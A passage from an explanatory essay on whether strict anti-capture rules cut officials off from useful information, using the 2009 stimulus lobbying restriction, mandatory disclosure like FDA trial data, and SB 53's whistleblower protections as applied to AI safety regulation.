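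### Do strict rules silence useful information?

Rules against capture can stop officials from getting information they need. In March 2009 the Obama administration barred registered lobbyists from speaking to officials about particular projects in its economic stimulus, though they could still write. The American Civil Liberties Union and an ethics watchdog joined the lobbyists' association in protest. They pointed out that a bank's chief executive could still telephone officials, while a charity's registered lobbyist could not. The White House soon applied the restriction to everyone, but only while officials were judging competitive applications.

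The revised rule addresses part of the objection, because it restricts a type of contact rather than a type of person. Officials can also put what they hear on the public record and let critics respond. But a company won't volunteer a weakness in its product if its rivals and their lawyers will read about it. Confidential access for evaluators avoids that problem, but it leads to the redactions that METR described.

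Governments can require companies to disclose information rather than rely on them to volunteer it. A company cannot sell a new drug without submitting trial data to the FDA, and an AI law could similarly make test results a condition of release. However, officials can demand only what they know to ask for, and in a new field they may not know what the dangers are. SB 53 partly addresses this problem by protecting employees who report safety concerns, since an engineer can warn the state about something no official has thought to ask about.
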